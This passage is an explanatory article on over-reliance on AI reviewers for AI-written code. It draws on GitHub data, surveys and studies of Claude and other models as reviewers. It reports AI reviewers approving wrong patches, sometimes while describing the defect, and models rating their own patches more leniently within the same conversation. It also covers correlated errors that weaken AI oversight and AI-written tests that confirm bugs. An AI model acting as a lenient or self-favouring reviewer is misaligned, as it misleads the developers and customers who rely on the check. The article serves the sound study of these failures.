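# Over-reliance on AI to check AI-generated code

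## How AI-written code is checked

Programmers have long asked a colleague to review a change to a program before it takes effect. Many now get much of their code from AI models, and they increasingly ask an AI model to review it too. Some use a chat assistant that writes a few lines on request. Others use a coding agent, a program in which an AI model edits files, runs commands and submits finished work with little supervision. The person who approves a change may be looking at code written entirely by AI that an AI model has already reviewed favourably.

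A *patch* is a proposed set of changes to a program's code. Many teams handle patches on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. There, a developer or an agent submits the patch as a *pull request* so that others can look at it before someone merges it into the project. The purposes listed in GitHub's *About pull requests* include catching bugs early and keeping a history of what changed and why. *Code review* means reading and testing a patch before merging it, to find defects and understand the change.

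In practice, human code review is often not very thorough. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals. This is a fairly low baseline for AI checking.

An *AI reviewer* is an AI model asked to judge or comment on a patch. *Self-review* is review of code by the same AI model that wrote it, either in the same session or in a new one that starts without the earlier conversation.

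### One small change, from request to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent for a function (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result) to total a customer's charges for the month. The shop's database keeps refunds in the same list as purchases, as positive amounts labeled as refunds. The developer knows this, or once did, but leaves it out of the request. At this stage only the developer can judge what the function should do, and most of the evidence is in the developer's head.

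The agent writes a function that adds up the month's entries. The code is short and reads well, but for a customer who bought items at $40 and $25 and then returned the $25 item, it gives $90 instead of the $40 owed.

The next check is a test, which runs the function on a known input and compares the result with an expected value. The agent has written one with purchases of $40 and $25 and an expected total of $65, and the function passes. Projects commonly run such tests automatically on every pull request, a practice called continuous integration. A mechanical comparison of two numbers decides whether the function passes. The test covers only the inputs that someone thought to include, and no one included a refund.

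The pull request then goes to an AI reviewer. On GitHub this might be Copilot, the company's AI assistant, which also comes as a coding agent. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own agent, so Copilot can review code that Copilot wrote. A review usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub's documentation. The reviewer has more evidence than in the test. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot can search the rest of the project and read linked issues, the written reports of what a project needs. Copilot may well flag the mistake if its search reaches the code that records refunds. Otherwise it may leave no comments, and a review without comments looks the same whether the patch is sound or Copilot missed something. By GitHub's count, Copilot leaves actionable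 feedback in 71% of its reviews and no comments in the other 29%.

By default, Copilot reviews a pull request by leaving comments, which don't affect whether a project will accept the patch. Since September 2026, each review has also included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires. With this setting on, it seems that a project requiring only one approval could merge a patch that no human had approved.

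Most projects presumably still call for human review. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists at least one approving review from another collaborator and a pass on all required automated checks as common requirements. In 2025 GitHub added a rule that, in projects requiring approvals, the developer who assigns a task to its Copilot coding agent cannot approve the result. Someone else must approve it, which adds a fresh reviewer but may leave the decision to a person who knows less about what the code was for.

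That colleague sees the request, the new code, passing tests and an AI review that reports no problems. Their agreement is weak evidence that the code is correct, because the code and the tests are both based on the same incomplete request. To find the defect, the colleague needs outside evidence, such as how the shop stores refunds or what the function returns for a customer who has returned something.

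GitHub enables the merge button once a change has the required number of approvals and passed checks. Nobody judges the code at this step. If someone adds new changes after Copilot has approved, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a human's. If nobody does, the function goes live and the shop starts to overcharge customers who return things.

### Over-reliance and reasonable delegation

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search for evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the colleague sees the empty review and never asks about refunds. In a *commission error*, a person acts on the system's wrong advice. For example, if the AI reviewer had recommended rounding every charge to the nearest dollar before adding, and the developer had accepted,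 a correct total would have become wrong.

*Satisficing* means stopping at the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best. A developer who tries the function on one customer, gets the right total and moves on is satisficing, whether or not AI is involved. Satisficing overlaps with automation bias, but it concerns when a person stops looking rather than whose evidence they use.

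Accepting an AI's code, or its verdict on code, without a further check is not necessarily a mistake. Nobody can check everything, and a developer who re-derived every line of a patch would gain nothing from having an AI write it. *Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's output or verdicts more often than their accuracy warrants. Telling it apart from sensible delegation requires comparing the effort of a further check with the trouble it would save.

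Let p be the probability that the patch is wrong, given everything the developer has seen so far. Let q be the probability that one more check would reveal the defect, H the harm if the defect goes live, and C the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

p × q × H > C

and skipping it is an error only in that case. With some invented numbers for the billing function: a 4% chance of a defect, an even chance that twenty minutes of trying unusual customers would expose it, and $5,000 in corrections and lost custom if it went live. The check saves $100 on average. If the twenty minutes cost $30, the developer should spend them. Now put the same function in a script that someone will run once to draw a rough chart, where a wrong total does $50 of damage. The check saves $1, and the developer should skip it.

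Whether a developer over-relied on AI depends on whether their policy for checking code made sense given what they could have known, so a single outcome is weak evidence either way. A developer who skips the check on the billing function is over-relying even if the code works, while one who skips it on the chart script is not, even if the chart is wrong. To choose a sensible policy, the developer needs some idea of p, the probability that the code is wrong. An AI reviewer's approval should lower p by an amount that depends on how often the reviewer approves wrong patches. A developer who lowers their estimate by more than that is over-relying, even if most of the approvals turn out to be right.

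Some companies already delegate this way. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) quotes Harjot Gill, chief executive of the AI code review company CodeRabbit, as saying that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out with no human review. CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review can't skip review again until their record improves. Gill would send changes to payment logic, such as the shop's billing function, and changes to access rules or database structure to an engineer who owns that area, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

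### How common the practice is

The most direct figure comes from a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering managers, in which 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said that their organisations have clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Kerner reported the survey in November 2026. It had 377 participants, all engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it.

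CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review, so it has an interest in results that present review as overstretched (45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software). Because its reviewer is separate from the coding agents, it also has an interest in results that make those agents look like poor judges of their own work. The results are still worth considering, but a sponsored survey of 377 people can't establish the true rate to within a few points.

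In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, so the 47% does not mean that half of these organisations have dropped human review. But these reviews are not always thorough, as 58% said that developers understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said that developers mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Some 74% always or usually have a human verify what an AI review tool flags. This guards well against commission errors but not against omission errors such as the shop's refund defect, which the tool did not flag.

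Two further answers bear on whether these organisations could recognise over-reliance. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, which makes it hard to focus checking where H is large. Only 22% said that their organisations track the defects that reach production, which are the most obvious data for estimating p.

Other surveys asked different questions, so their figures don't form a trend with this one. LeadDev also reported in 2026 that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in its 2025 report. *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), a survey of 500 engineering leaders that the software delivery company Harness ran with LeadDev, found that 57% still had humans review every line of AI-generated code.

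Public records can show how often AI reviews AI-written code without relying on self-reports. In the largest count, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to April 2026 for the signatures that AI products leave in text and account names. They identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. In 208,145 of these reviewed pull requests, at least one reviewer was the same product that had written the code. Such same-product cases rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third.

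How often the same product writes and reviews a pull request varies widely. Where Copilot wrote the pull request and an AI reviewed it, Copilot was a reviewer 96% of the time. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same-product share was 0.5%. These shares only approximate how often a model reviews its own code, because one product may run several models and two products may share one. The counts are also lower bounds, because they miss agents that leave no signature. Among the cases with usable timestamps, the median wait for a first AI review was 4.7 minutes when the products matched and 1.2 minutes when they differed, so a human who opens the pull request an hour later will often find the AI's comments already there.

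Duma and colleagues used a narrower sample, projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), and also recorded human reviews. They compared pull requests by agents with those by humans in the same projects.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | AI review only | Some human participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By AI agents, all projects in the sample | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
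| By AI agents, projects with both kinds of author | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By humans, the same projects | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

AI reviewers were active on about 35% of the agents' pull requests in the full sample, including those that humans also reviewed. This is roughly four times the share that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found. Popular projects are probably more likely to have installed a review tool. The "no recorded review" column also includes pull requests that a maintainer read and accepted without recording a review.

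Within the same projects (the lower two rows), humans visibly took part about equally often whether the author was an agent or a person, which doesn't fit the idea that people simply accept AI code without checking it. But 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on pull requests by humans. Some of what looks like human review of agents' pull requests is therefore a person operating the agent. The remaining comments are not all scrutiny either, since Duma and colleagues counted a bare "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review.

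Skipping review entirely seems to be getting rarer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among public projects that received pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The figures are based on visible traces of review, which may not reflect how closely anyone read the code.

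## What an AI model's approval is worth

How much an AI reviewer's approval should lower a developer's estimate that a patch is wrong depends on the reviewer's rates of *false acceptance* (approving a wrong patch) and *false alarm* (rejecting a correct one). A reviewer that approved every patch would never raise a false alarm, but its approvals would be no evidence that a patch was correct.

*Plausible-but-wrong patches* look right and pass a project's tests but fail stricter ones. One example is the shop's billing function, which adds refunds to the bill but passes its only test. Such patches are a better test of a reviewer than patches that fail the project's tests, which would be caught without a reviewer.

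### Ninety patches and three reviewers

The most direct measurement so far comes from Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* In November 2026 they gave 90 patches to three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, Opus (the strongest) and the smaller, cheaper Sonnet and Haiku. Coding agents had written the patches to fix reported problems in Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problem reports on GitHub, so the benchmark would count them all as solutions. Shen and colleagues labeled each patch correct or wrong using stricter tests from a project called SWE-ABS, then rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11. The final set had 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

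Each reviewer had the problem report, the project's code and the patch. It could run commands and write tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the stricter tests. It was told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, not for bad style. Each model reviewed each patch three times, at low, medium and high *effort*, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

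| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches approved (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
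| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Even the best setting, Opus at high effort, approved 25 of the 55 wrong patches. False alarms were much rarer, so these reviewers lean heavily towards approval. That may depend on the instructions, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make models over-criticise correct code.

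More effort reduced false acceptance in all three models. The evidence is strongest for Opus, because Shen and colleagues publicly registered that part of the study and its hypotheses before running it. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had approved at low effort, and approved only one that it had caught. Almost all of this improvement came from raising effort from low to medium. Going from medium to high caught one more patch and cost 27% more. Sonnet and Haiku gained more from going from medium to high (6 and 7 patches). Haiku at high effort cost about 8% as much as Opus at medium, and 90 patches are too few to tell whether it is a worse reviewer.

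Some of the low-effort approvals involved hardly any review. Opus approved 18 patches at low effort without any recorded thinking, and 6 of those were wrong.

All of these rates come from one project, whose code and fixes have been public for years. Opus had evidently seen many of the official fixes in training, because when given only the problem report, it reproduced 67% of the lines they changed, not counting lines that appeared in the report. This familiarity didn't seem to help, since at high effort Opus approved 57% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole official fix and 31% when it could reproduce only part of it. Perhaps it compares a patch with the fix it memorized and stops checking once the two look alike, but the problems whose fixes it memorized may also be harder to review.

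Two of the three authors have a stake in the subject. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that requires an AI review before code goes out, and Zhang is part of the same project. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, also wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper. Still, the main conclusion is that no setting is a strong gate against plausible-but-wrong patches, which goes against Shen and Zhang's interest in such a tool.

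### What is left after approval

Shen and colleagues found that the stricter tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary benchmark tests. At that rate, an AI reviewer given 1,000 such patches would receive 167 wrong ones and 833 correct ones.

Opus at high effort approves 45% of the 167 wrong patches, or 76. It rejects 2 in 35 of the correct patches, or 48, and approves the other 785. A developer who merges everything it approves merges 861 patches, of which 76 (8.8%) are wrong. Haiku at low effort rejects correct patches at the same rate but approves 78% of the wrong ones.

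| | No AI review | Opus, high effort | Haiku, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved patches | 1,000 | 861 | 916 |
| Wrong patches among them | 167 (16.7%) | 76 (8.8%) | 131 (14.3%) |
| Rejected patches | 0 | 139 | 84 |
| Correct patches among them | 0 | 48 | 48 |

The best of the nine settings roughly halves the share of wrong patches, and the worst barely changes it. More than half of the patches that Haiku rejects at low effort are correct, so its rejections are unreliable too.

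The same sum works for any starting point. If the odds that a patch is wrong are its chance of being wrong divided by its chance of being right, then

odds after approval = odds before × false acceptance ÷ (1 − false alarm)

The multiplier is about 0.48 (0.45 ÷ 0.94) for Opus at high effort and about 0.83 for Haiku at low effort. A reviewer that approved at random would have a multiplier of 1.

Now go back to the billing function, with its invented 4% chance of a defect. Approval by Opus at high effort would bring that down to about 2%. Twenty minutes of trying unusual customers was worth $100 on average before the approval, and it is worth about $49 after it. At a cost of $30, the developer should still do it. A developer who skips the check because "the AI already approved it" is treating a multiplier of 0.48 as if it were close to zero. (The sum assumes that the extra check is still as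 likely as before to expose a defect. If the defects that slip past the AI are also the ones that people find hardest, the check is worth less than $49.)

### How wrong the wrong patches were

SWE-ABS derives its stricter tests from the official fixes, which can do things that the problem report doesn't require. A patch that fails such a test may therefore still solve the reported problem. Of the 55 wrong patches, 52 failed a test, and a model classified each of these by whether the report required the behaviour that the failing test checks. It classified the behaviour as required for only 6, not required for 32 and unclear for 14. The other 3 patches failed no test, but were relabelled as wrong when the labels were rechecked, because each mishandles some input that the official fix handles.

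The 32 disputed patches affect the false-acceptance rates considerably. Opus at high effort approved 17 of them, but only 1 of the 6 patches that clearly broke a stated requirement. Without the disputed patches, its false-acceptance rate falls to 8 of 23 (35%), and Haiku's at low effort falls to 17 of 23 (74%). With only 23 patches left, the study can no longer firmly show that high effort beats low effort in any model.

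Claude Opus 5.5 itself judged the disputed patches. It already knew the overall pattern of the Opus results, and no person checked its answers, so 32 is a rough figure. If all 32 patches are correct and the same proportions hold among the 1,000, then only about 70 of the 1,000 are wrong. Opus approves 24 of those at high effort, so fewer than 3% of its approvals would be mistakes. But Opus also rejected 15 of the 32 disputed patches, and if those were correct, about two-thirds of its 139 rejections would be false alarms. The reviewer does not separate good patches from bad ones very well under either set of labels, because its approvals look bad under the stricter labels and its rejections look bad under the looser ones.

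A review that only compares code with the request can also miss what the project needs. The shop's request never mentioned refunds, so a judge who compared the billing function with it would say that handling refunds was not required, and the shop would still overcharge its customers. Some of the 32 may be patches like this, which match the report but don't do what the project needed.

### Comments and verdicts

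AI reviewers often described the defect in a patch and approved it anyway. Across all nine settings, Shen and colleagues recorded 290 approvals of wrong patches, and in 111 of them the written feedback described the behaviour that made the patch wrong. (Language models also judged whether the feedback did so.) Opus at high effort rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches but described the defect in 36, including 14 that it approved. Reading the comments therefore gives a developer more information than the verdict alone.

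This helps to explain why other measurements make AI reviewers look better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. A reviewer succeeded if any of its top five comments identified the bug. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5 running in Copilot's command-line tool, succeeded in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, scored 47.7%, so figures for AI review go out of date quickly.

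About half of the bugs in the benchmark got past the original human review and were found only after the merge. Opus 5 found 64.2% of these, which is a strong argument for having an AI reviewer but much weaker evidence about what its silence or approval means. Every pull request in the benchmark contained a known bug, so the benchmark can't measure how often the reviewer criticises sound code. A reviewer also gets full credit for one good comment among four useless ones. Most of the authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, but they conclude that agents should work without human review only on narrow, low-consequence changes.

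Detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two of the company's private code collections. This was partly because only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To find the rest, a reviewer has to know something about the project or run the code, and the agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%.

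Sometimes the patch itself misled the models. In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both gave the code's intended behavior. The code didn't behave that way, but all the models endorsed it. In another case, Opus 5 treated the defective line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

The refund defect is hard to detect for the same reason as the private bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI reviewers checked code with bugs of this type without being told what the code should do. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much knowledge of the business was needed to find the bug. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five reviews, the model objected to an assumption about sorting but declared the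 implementation correct. A panel of four models from three families had the same range of detection rates, so using other models did not make up for the missing requirement.

### Reviewing one's own code

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models review their own patches less well in the conversation that produced them. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. They gave the rating in the same response, in the next turn, or in a new conversation that presented the patch as a proposal from an unnamed source. The benchmark's tests then showed which patches were correct.

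When a model rated patches in a new conversation, a randomly chosen correct patch outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model gave its rating in the turn after the patch, and to 89% when it did so in the same response, mostly because wrong patches received higher scores. Khullar and colleagues tested patches with security holes and found that merely telling a model it had written a patch made little difference, so the higher scores seem to come from the patch appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer.

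Even 89% is much better than the results for Django, but the tasks are not equally hard. The wrong patches here failed the benchmark's ordinary tests, which all of Shen and colleagues' patches had passed.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found less benefit from reviewing work in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 had written ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Song scored the reviews on a measure that combines how many planted errors a review finds with how many of its comments identify one. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new session also lacked the original request, and not knowing the purpose of the work could easily have offset any benefit of a fresh look.

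A model might also favour code written in its own style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to short Python tasks without knowing who had written them. Claude chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 11.8 percentage points more often than a neutral model did. But Claude's solutions tend to include a docstring (a description at the top of a function), while DeepSeek's are terse. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude chose it 84% of the time. Claude's preference for its own code disappeared once the researchers removed such differences in style, and DeepSeek had preferred Claude's code from the start. The effect can still matter in practice, because a model that both writes and prefers well-documented code will tend to favour its own, even if it doesn't recognise it. Developers should probably worry less about self-preference than about neat documentation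 swaying an AI reviewer, whoever wrote the code.

Other evidence also suggests that favouritism is a minor problem for code. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on revising work against checkable instructions and found little or no self-preference. On GitHub, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared how many comments AI products leave on their own pull requests and on other products'. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own and 1.49 on the rest. Two other products showed proportionally similar gaps, while OpenAI's Codex left about as many comments on its own as on others'. More comments don't make a better review, and the two groups of pull requests may differ in size and difficulty, but none of these products left markedly fewer comments on its own work.

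### Asking a different model

A different model might catch mistakes that a model misses in its own work. Song compared pairs of reviews using the 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work, each in a new session, together found 64 errors (42.7%). One such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, with a plausible range of about 7 to 22 points.

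This result may just reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one. On the ten programs alone, the model that wrote them was the best single reviewer.

The records are also questionable. Song worked alone, and an audit found that in one run 92% of the supposed review comments appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that run, but the other same-model records contain no raw model output either, so nobody can verify them. A program decided which comments matched which planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It compared the comments with Korean text, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main run were in English,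 which may have lowered their scores. The main run was also a favorable one. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and same-model pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, using 116 programming-contest problems with hidden tests. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer that couldn't run code either kept or replaced it.

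| Author of the draft | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Self-review helped Codex, which repaired 21 of its own failed solutions and broke 6 good ones. Claude fixed 3 of its own and broke 3. Claude's review of Codex's solutions helped a lot, but Codex's review of Claude's did harm, fixing 3 and breaking 13. The strength of the reviewer relative to the author seems to matter more than whether they are different models. The problems were short and self-contained, with complete written requirements, which is the easiest case for a reviewer.

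Yang and colleagues pooled three AI reviews of each pull request. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 49.0% of the bugs that the original human review had missed. Three reviews by that model found 53.6%, and three by different models found 52.8%, so mixing models brought no further gain. Both arrangements cost more than three times as much as a single review.

Extra reviewers add so little because they tend to miss the same things. In Shen and colleagues' data, Opus at medium effort approved 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort approved 28. If their mistakes were independent, both would have approved about 13 of the same patches. They both approved 21, a correlation of about 0.57, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones. Among the 1,000 patches, Opus alone would approve 79 wrong ones. Requiring Haiku's approval as well would reduce that to 64, while an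 independent reviewer with Haiku's error rates would reduce it to 40. Some of this agreement may come from both models sensibly approving patches with disputed labels, and the two models are also from the same company. Asking the same model again probably helps even less. When Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, it gave the same verdict every time.

AI models also tend to make the same mistakes on tasks other than coding. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*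 (2025) found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second good model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Similar training is the most likely cause. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models tend to reproduce bugs from their training data, and that training on a bug affects them more than training on its fix. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models given identical requests for small automation tools produced the same kinds of security hole in the same places. For example, every program that sent email let an outsider insert commands into the message template.

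Simple mistakes are less uniform across models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) traced many failures that looked different to the same underlying fault, but some faults belonged mainly to a few models. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that shared one timeout problem, and the strongest models avoided it. A strong reviewer can therefore help catch a weaker author's routine errors, as Claude did with Codex's, and still miss the same harder ones.

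### Tests written from the code

Approval usually comes with passing tests, and an agent may have written those tests too. A test needs an expected result, and a model that works out that result by reading the code will tend to copy whatever the code does, including its bugs. Suppose a developer asks the shop's agent to add a test for refunds, and the agent uses a customer with purchases of $40 and $25 and a $25 refund. If it works out the total from its own function, it may set the expected result at $90 instead of $40. That test will pass now and fail when someone fixes the bug.

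Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests written by a language model confirm a fault instead of revealing it. They took 145 pull requests from three scientific and data-analysis projects written in Python and inserted faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. They then asked a language model to write tests for the changed code without showing it the correct version. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests confirmed the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest passed on both versions or failed on both, so they did not distinguish the faulty code from the correct code.

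The results would look worse in normal practice, because tools that generate tests usually discard any test that fails on the current code, which includes every test that reveals a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept such tests so they could count them. Of the tests that confirmed faults, 83% to 91% still passed only on the faulty code after several later changes to the project. The inserted faults were artificial, and real bugs may behave differently. But the result agrees with earlier work they cite, in which writing tests from faulty code cut the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%.

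Writing the tests from the requirement should avoid the problem, and there is a little evidence that it does. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models saw a written requirement for each of ten real bugs, but not the code. The expected results they wrote agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. However, the researchers had derived each requirement from the eventual fix, so it already included what the original programmer had missed. The shop's request didn't mention refunds, so a model writing tests from it would have left them out too.

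### Taking a tool's word for it

AI reviewers also rely on other tools, and they show something like human automation bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models use notes from a code-analysis program to audit functions for security holes. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances, for example that the code checked a value before using it, with a citation to the line where the check supposedly was. Others were false alarms, which reported a check as missing when it was there. The models could have identified any of the false notes by reading the function they were auditing.

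False alarms usually didn't mislead the models, but false assurances often did. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced any model's accuracy. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on safe functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. A few models were not misled by assurances, but some of those flagged most functions as vulnerable regardless of the notes.

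Pull requests often contain assurances, such as an agent's statement that the function handles refunds or an earlier AI review that called the tests thorough. Telling the models to treat such notes as claims to verify did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when they used a separate request to check each note against the code before the audit, then included in the audit the notes that had failed. When the assurances were false, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs of functions. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

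## How a developer decides that enough has been checked

No amount of checking rules out every defect, so a developer has to decide when to stop. The best-known account of how people make such decisions comes from the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon proposed that people examine options one at a time and take the first that meets their *aspiration level*, the standard that separates satisfactory options from unsatisfactory ones. This process, called satisficing, is simpler than comparing all the options and taking the best, which economists at the time usually assumed a rational person does. Simon saw no evidence that people can make such a comparison in a choice of any complexity.

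One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who would be satisfied with $15,000. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and takes one of $16,000 without finding out whether someone else would have paid $25,000. Chess players also search this way. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a game can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. In two positions he tried, a player looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one would have to examine fewer than 100 of these continuations.

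A developer reviewing code gathers evidence until it seems good enough. The colleague who reviews the shop's billing function might be satisfied once the tests pass and no reviewer objects. With an AI review, the code can meet that standard within a minute, before the colleague has thought about refunds.

Simon also suggested that the aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't, but that some people respond to easy success by considering fewer options. Coding agents make acceptable-looking patches very easy to get, so under this theory a developer might either start to demand more of each patch or stop looking at alternatives.

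### What one more check is worth

Simon also worked out that the house seller's best policy is to accept an offer only if it is at least as good as what the seller could expect by waiting. The earlier rule for checking code follows the same logic, in that the developer stops when another check would, on average, take more effort than it is worth.

Each check that finds nothing lowers the chance that a defect remains, so the next check is worth less. In the invented billing example, the function has a 4% chance of containing a $5,000 defect. Assume the developer can repeat the twenty-minute, $30 check, and that each check has an even chance of exposing the defect if it is still there. The table shows how much each check saves on average, before subtracting its cost, using the error rates that Shen and colleagues measured for two AI reviewers.

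| | No AI review | Approved by Haiku 5.5, low effort | Approved by Opus 5.5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | $100 | $83 | $49 |
| Second check | $51 | $42 | $25 |
| Third check | $26 | $21 | $12 |

Without an AI review, the developer should make two checks and skip the third. If Opus approves the code, the chance of a defect falls enough that the second check is no longer worth its cost, so the developer is right to skip it and save twenty minutes. If Haiku approves the code at low effort, the developer should still make both checks, because each is still worth more than $30.

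Over-reliance begins when a developer underestimates the remaining risk. After Opus approves the code, the true risk is about 2%, and a further check is worth its $30 cost if the risk is above 1.2%. A developer who estimates the risk at 1.5% is too optimistic but still makes the check. One who estimates it at 0.5% skips the check and loses about $19 on average, because the check would have saved an average of $49. The developer is unlikely to notice the mistake, since about 98 times out of 100 there was no defect to find.

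The rule depends on numbers that nobody knows. Simon pointed out that the ideal house seller would need almost complete information about future offers, and that people don't generally know what further search will cost them. Estimates of the risk in AI-written code also vary widely. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects judged patches by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected patches had only stylistic faults, but a fair number didn't fix the problem. The models, which ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, are now well out of date. The stricter tests for Django rejected about 17% of passing patches. A developer who starts from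 either figure should check much more than one who starts from 4%.

### How much less a developer can afford to check

An AI reviewer can make the final result worse if the developer responds by checking less. Suppose that a developer working alone misses 50% of wrong patches (a round number, not a measurement), and that someone correctly fixes every wrong patch the AI rejects. A wrong patch then gets through only if both the AI and the developer miss it:

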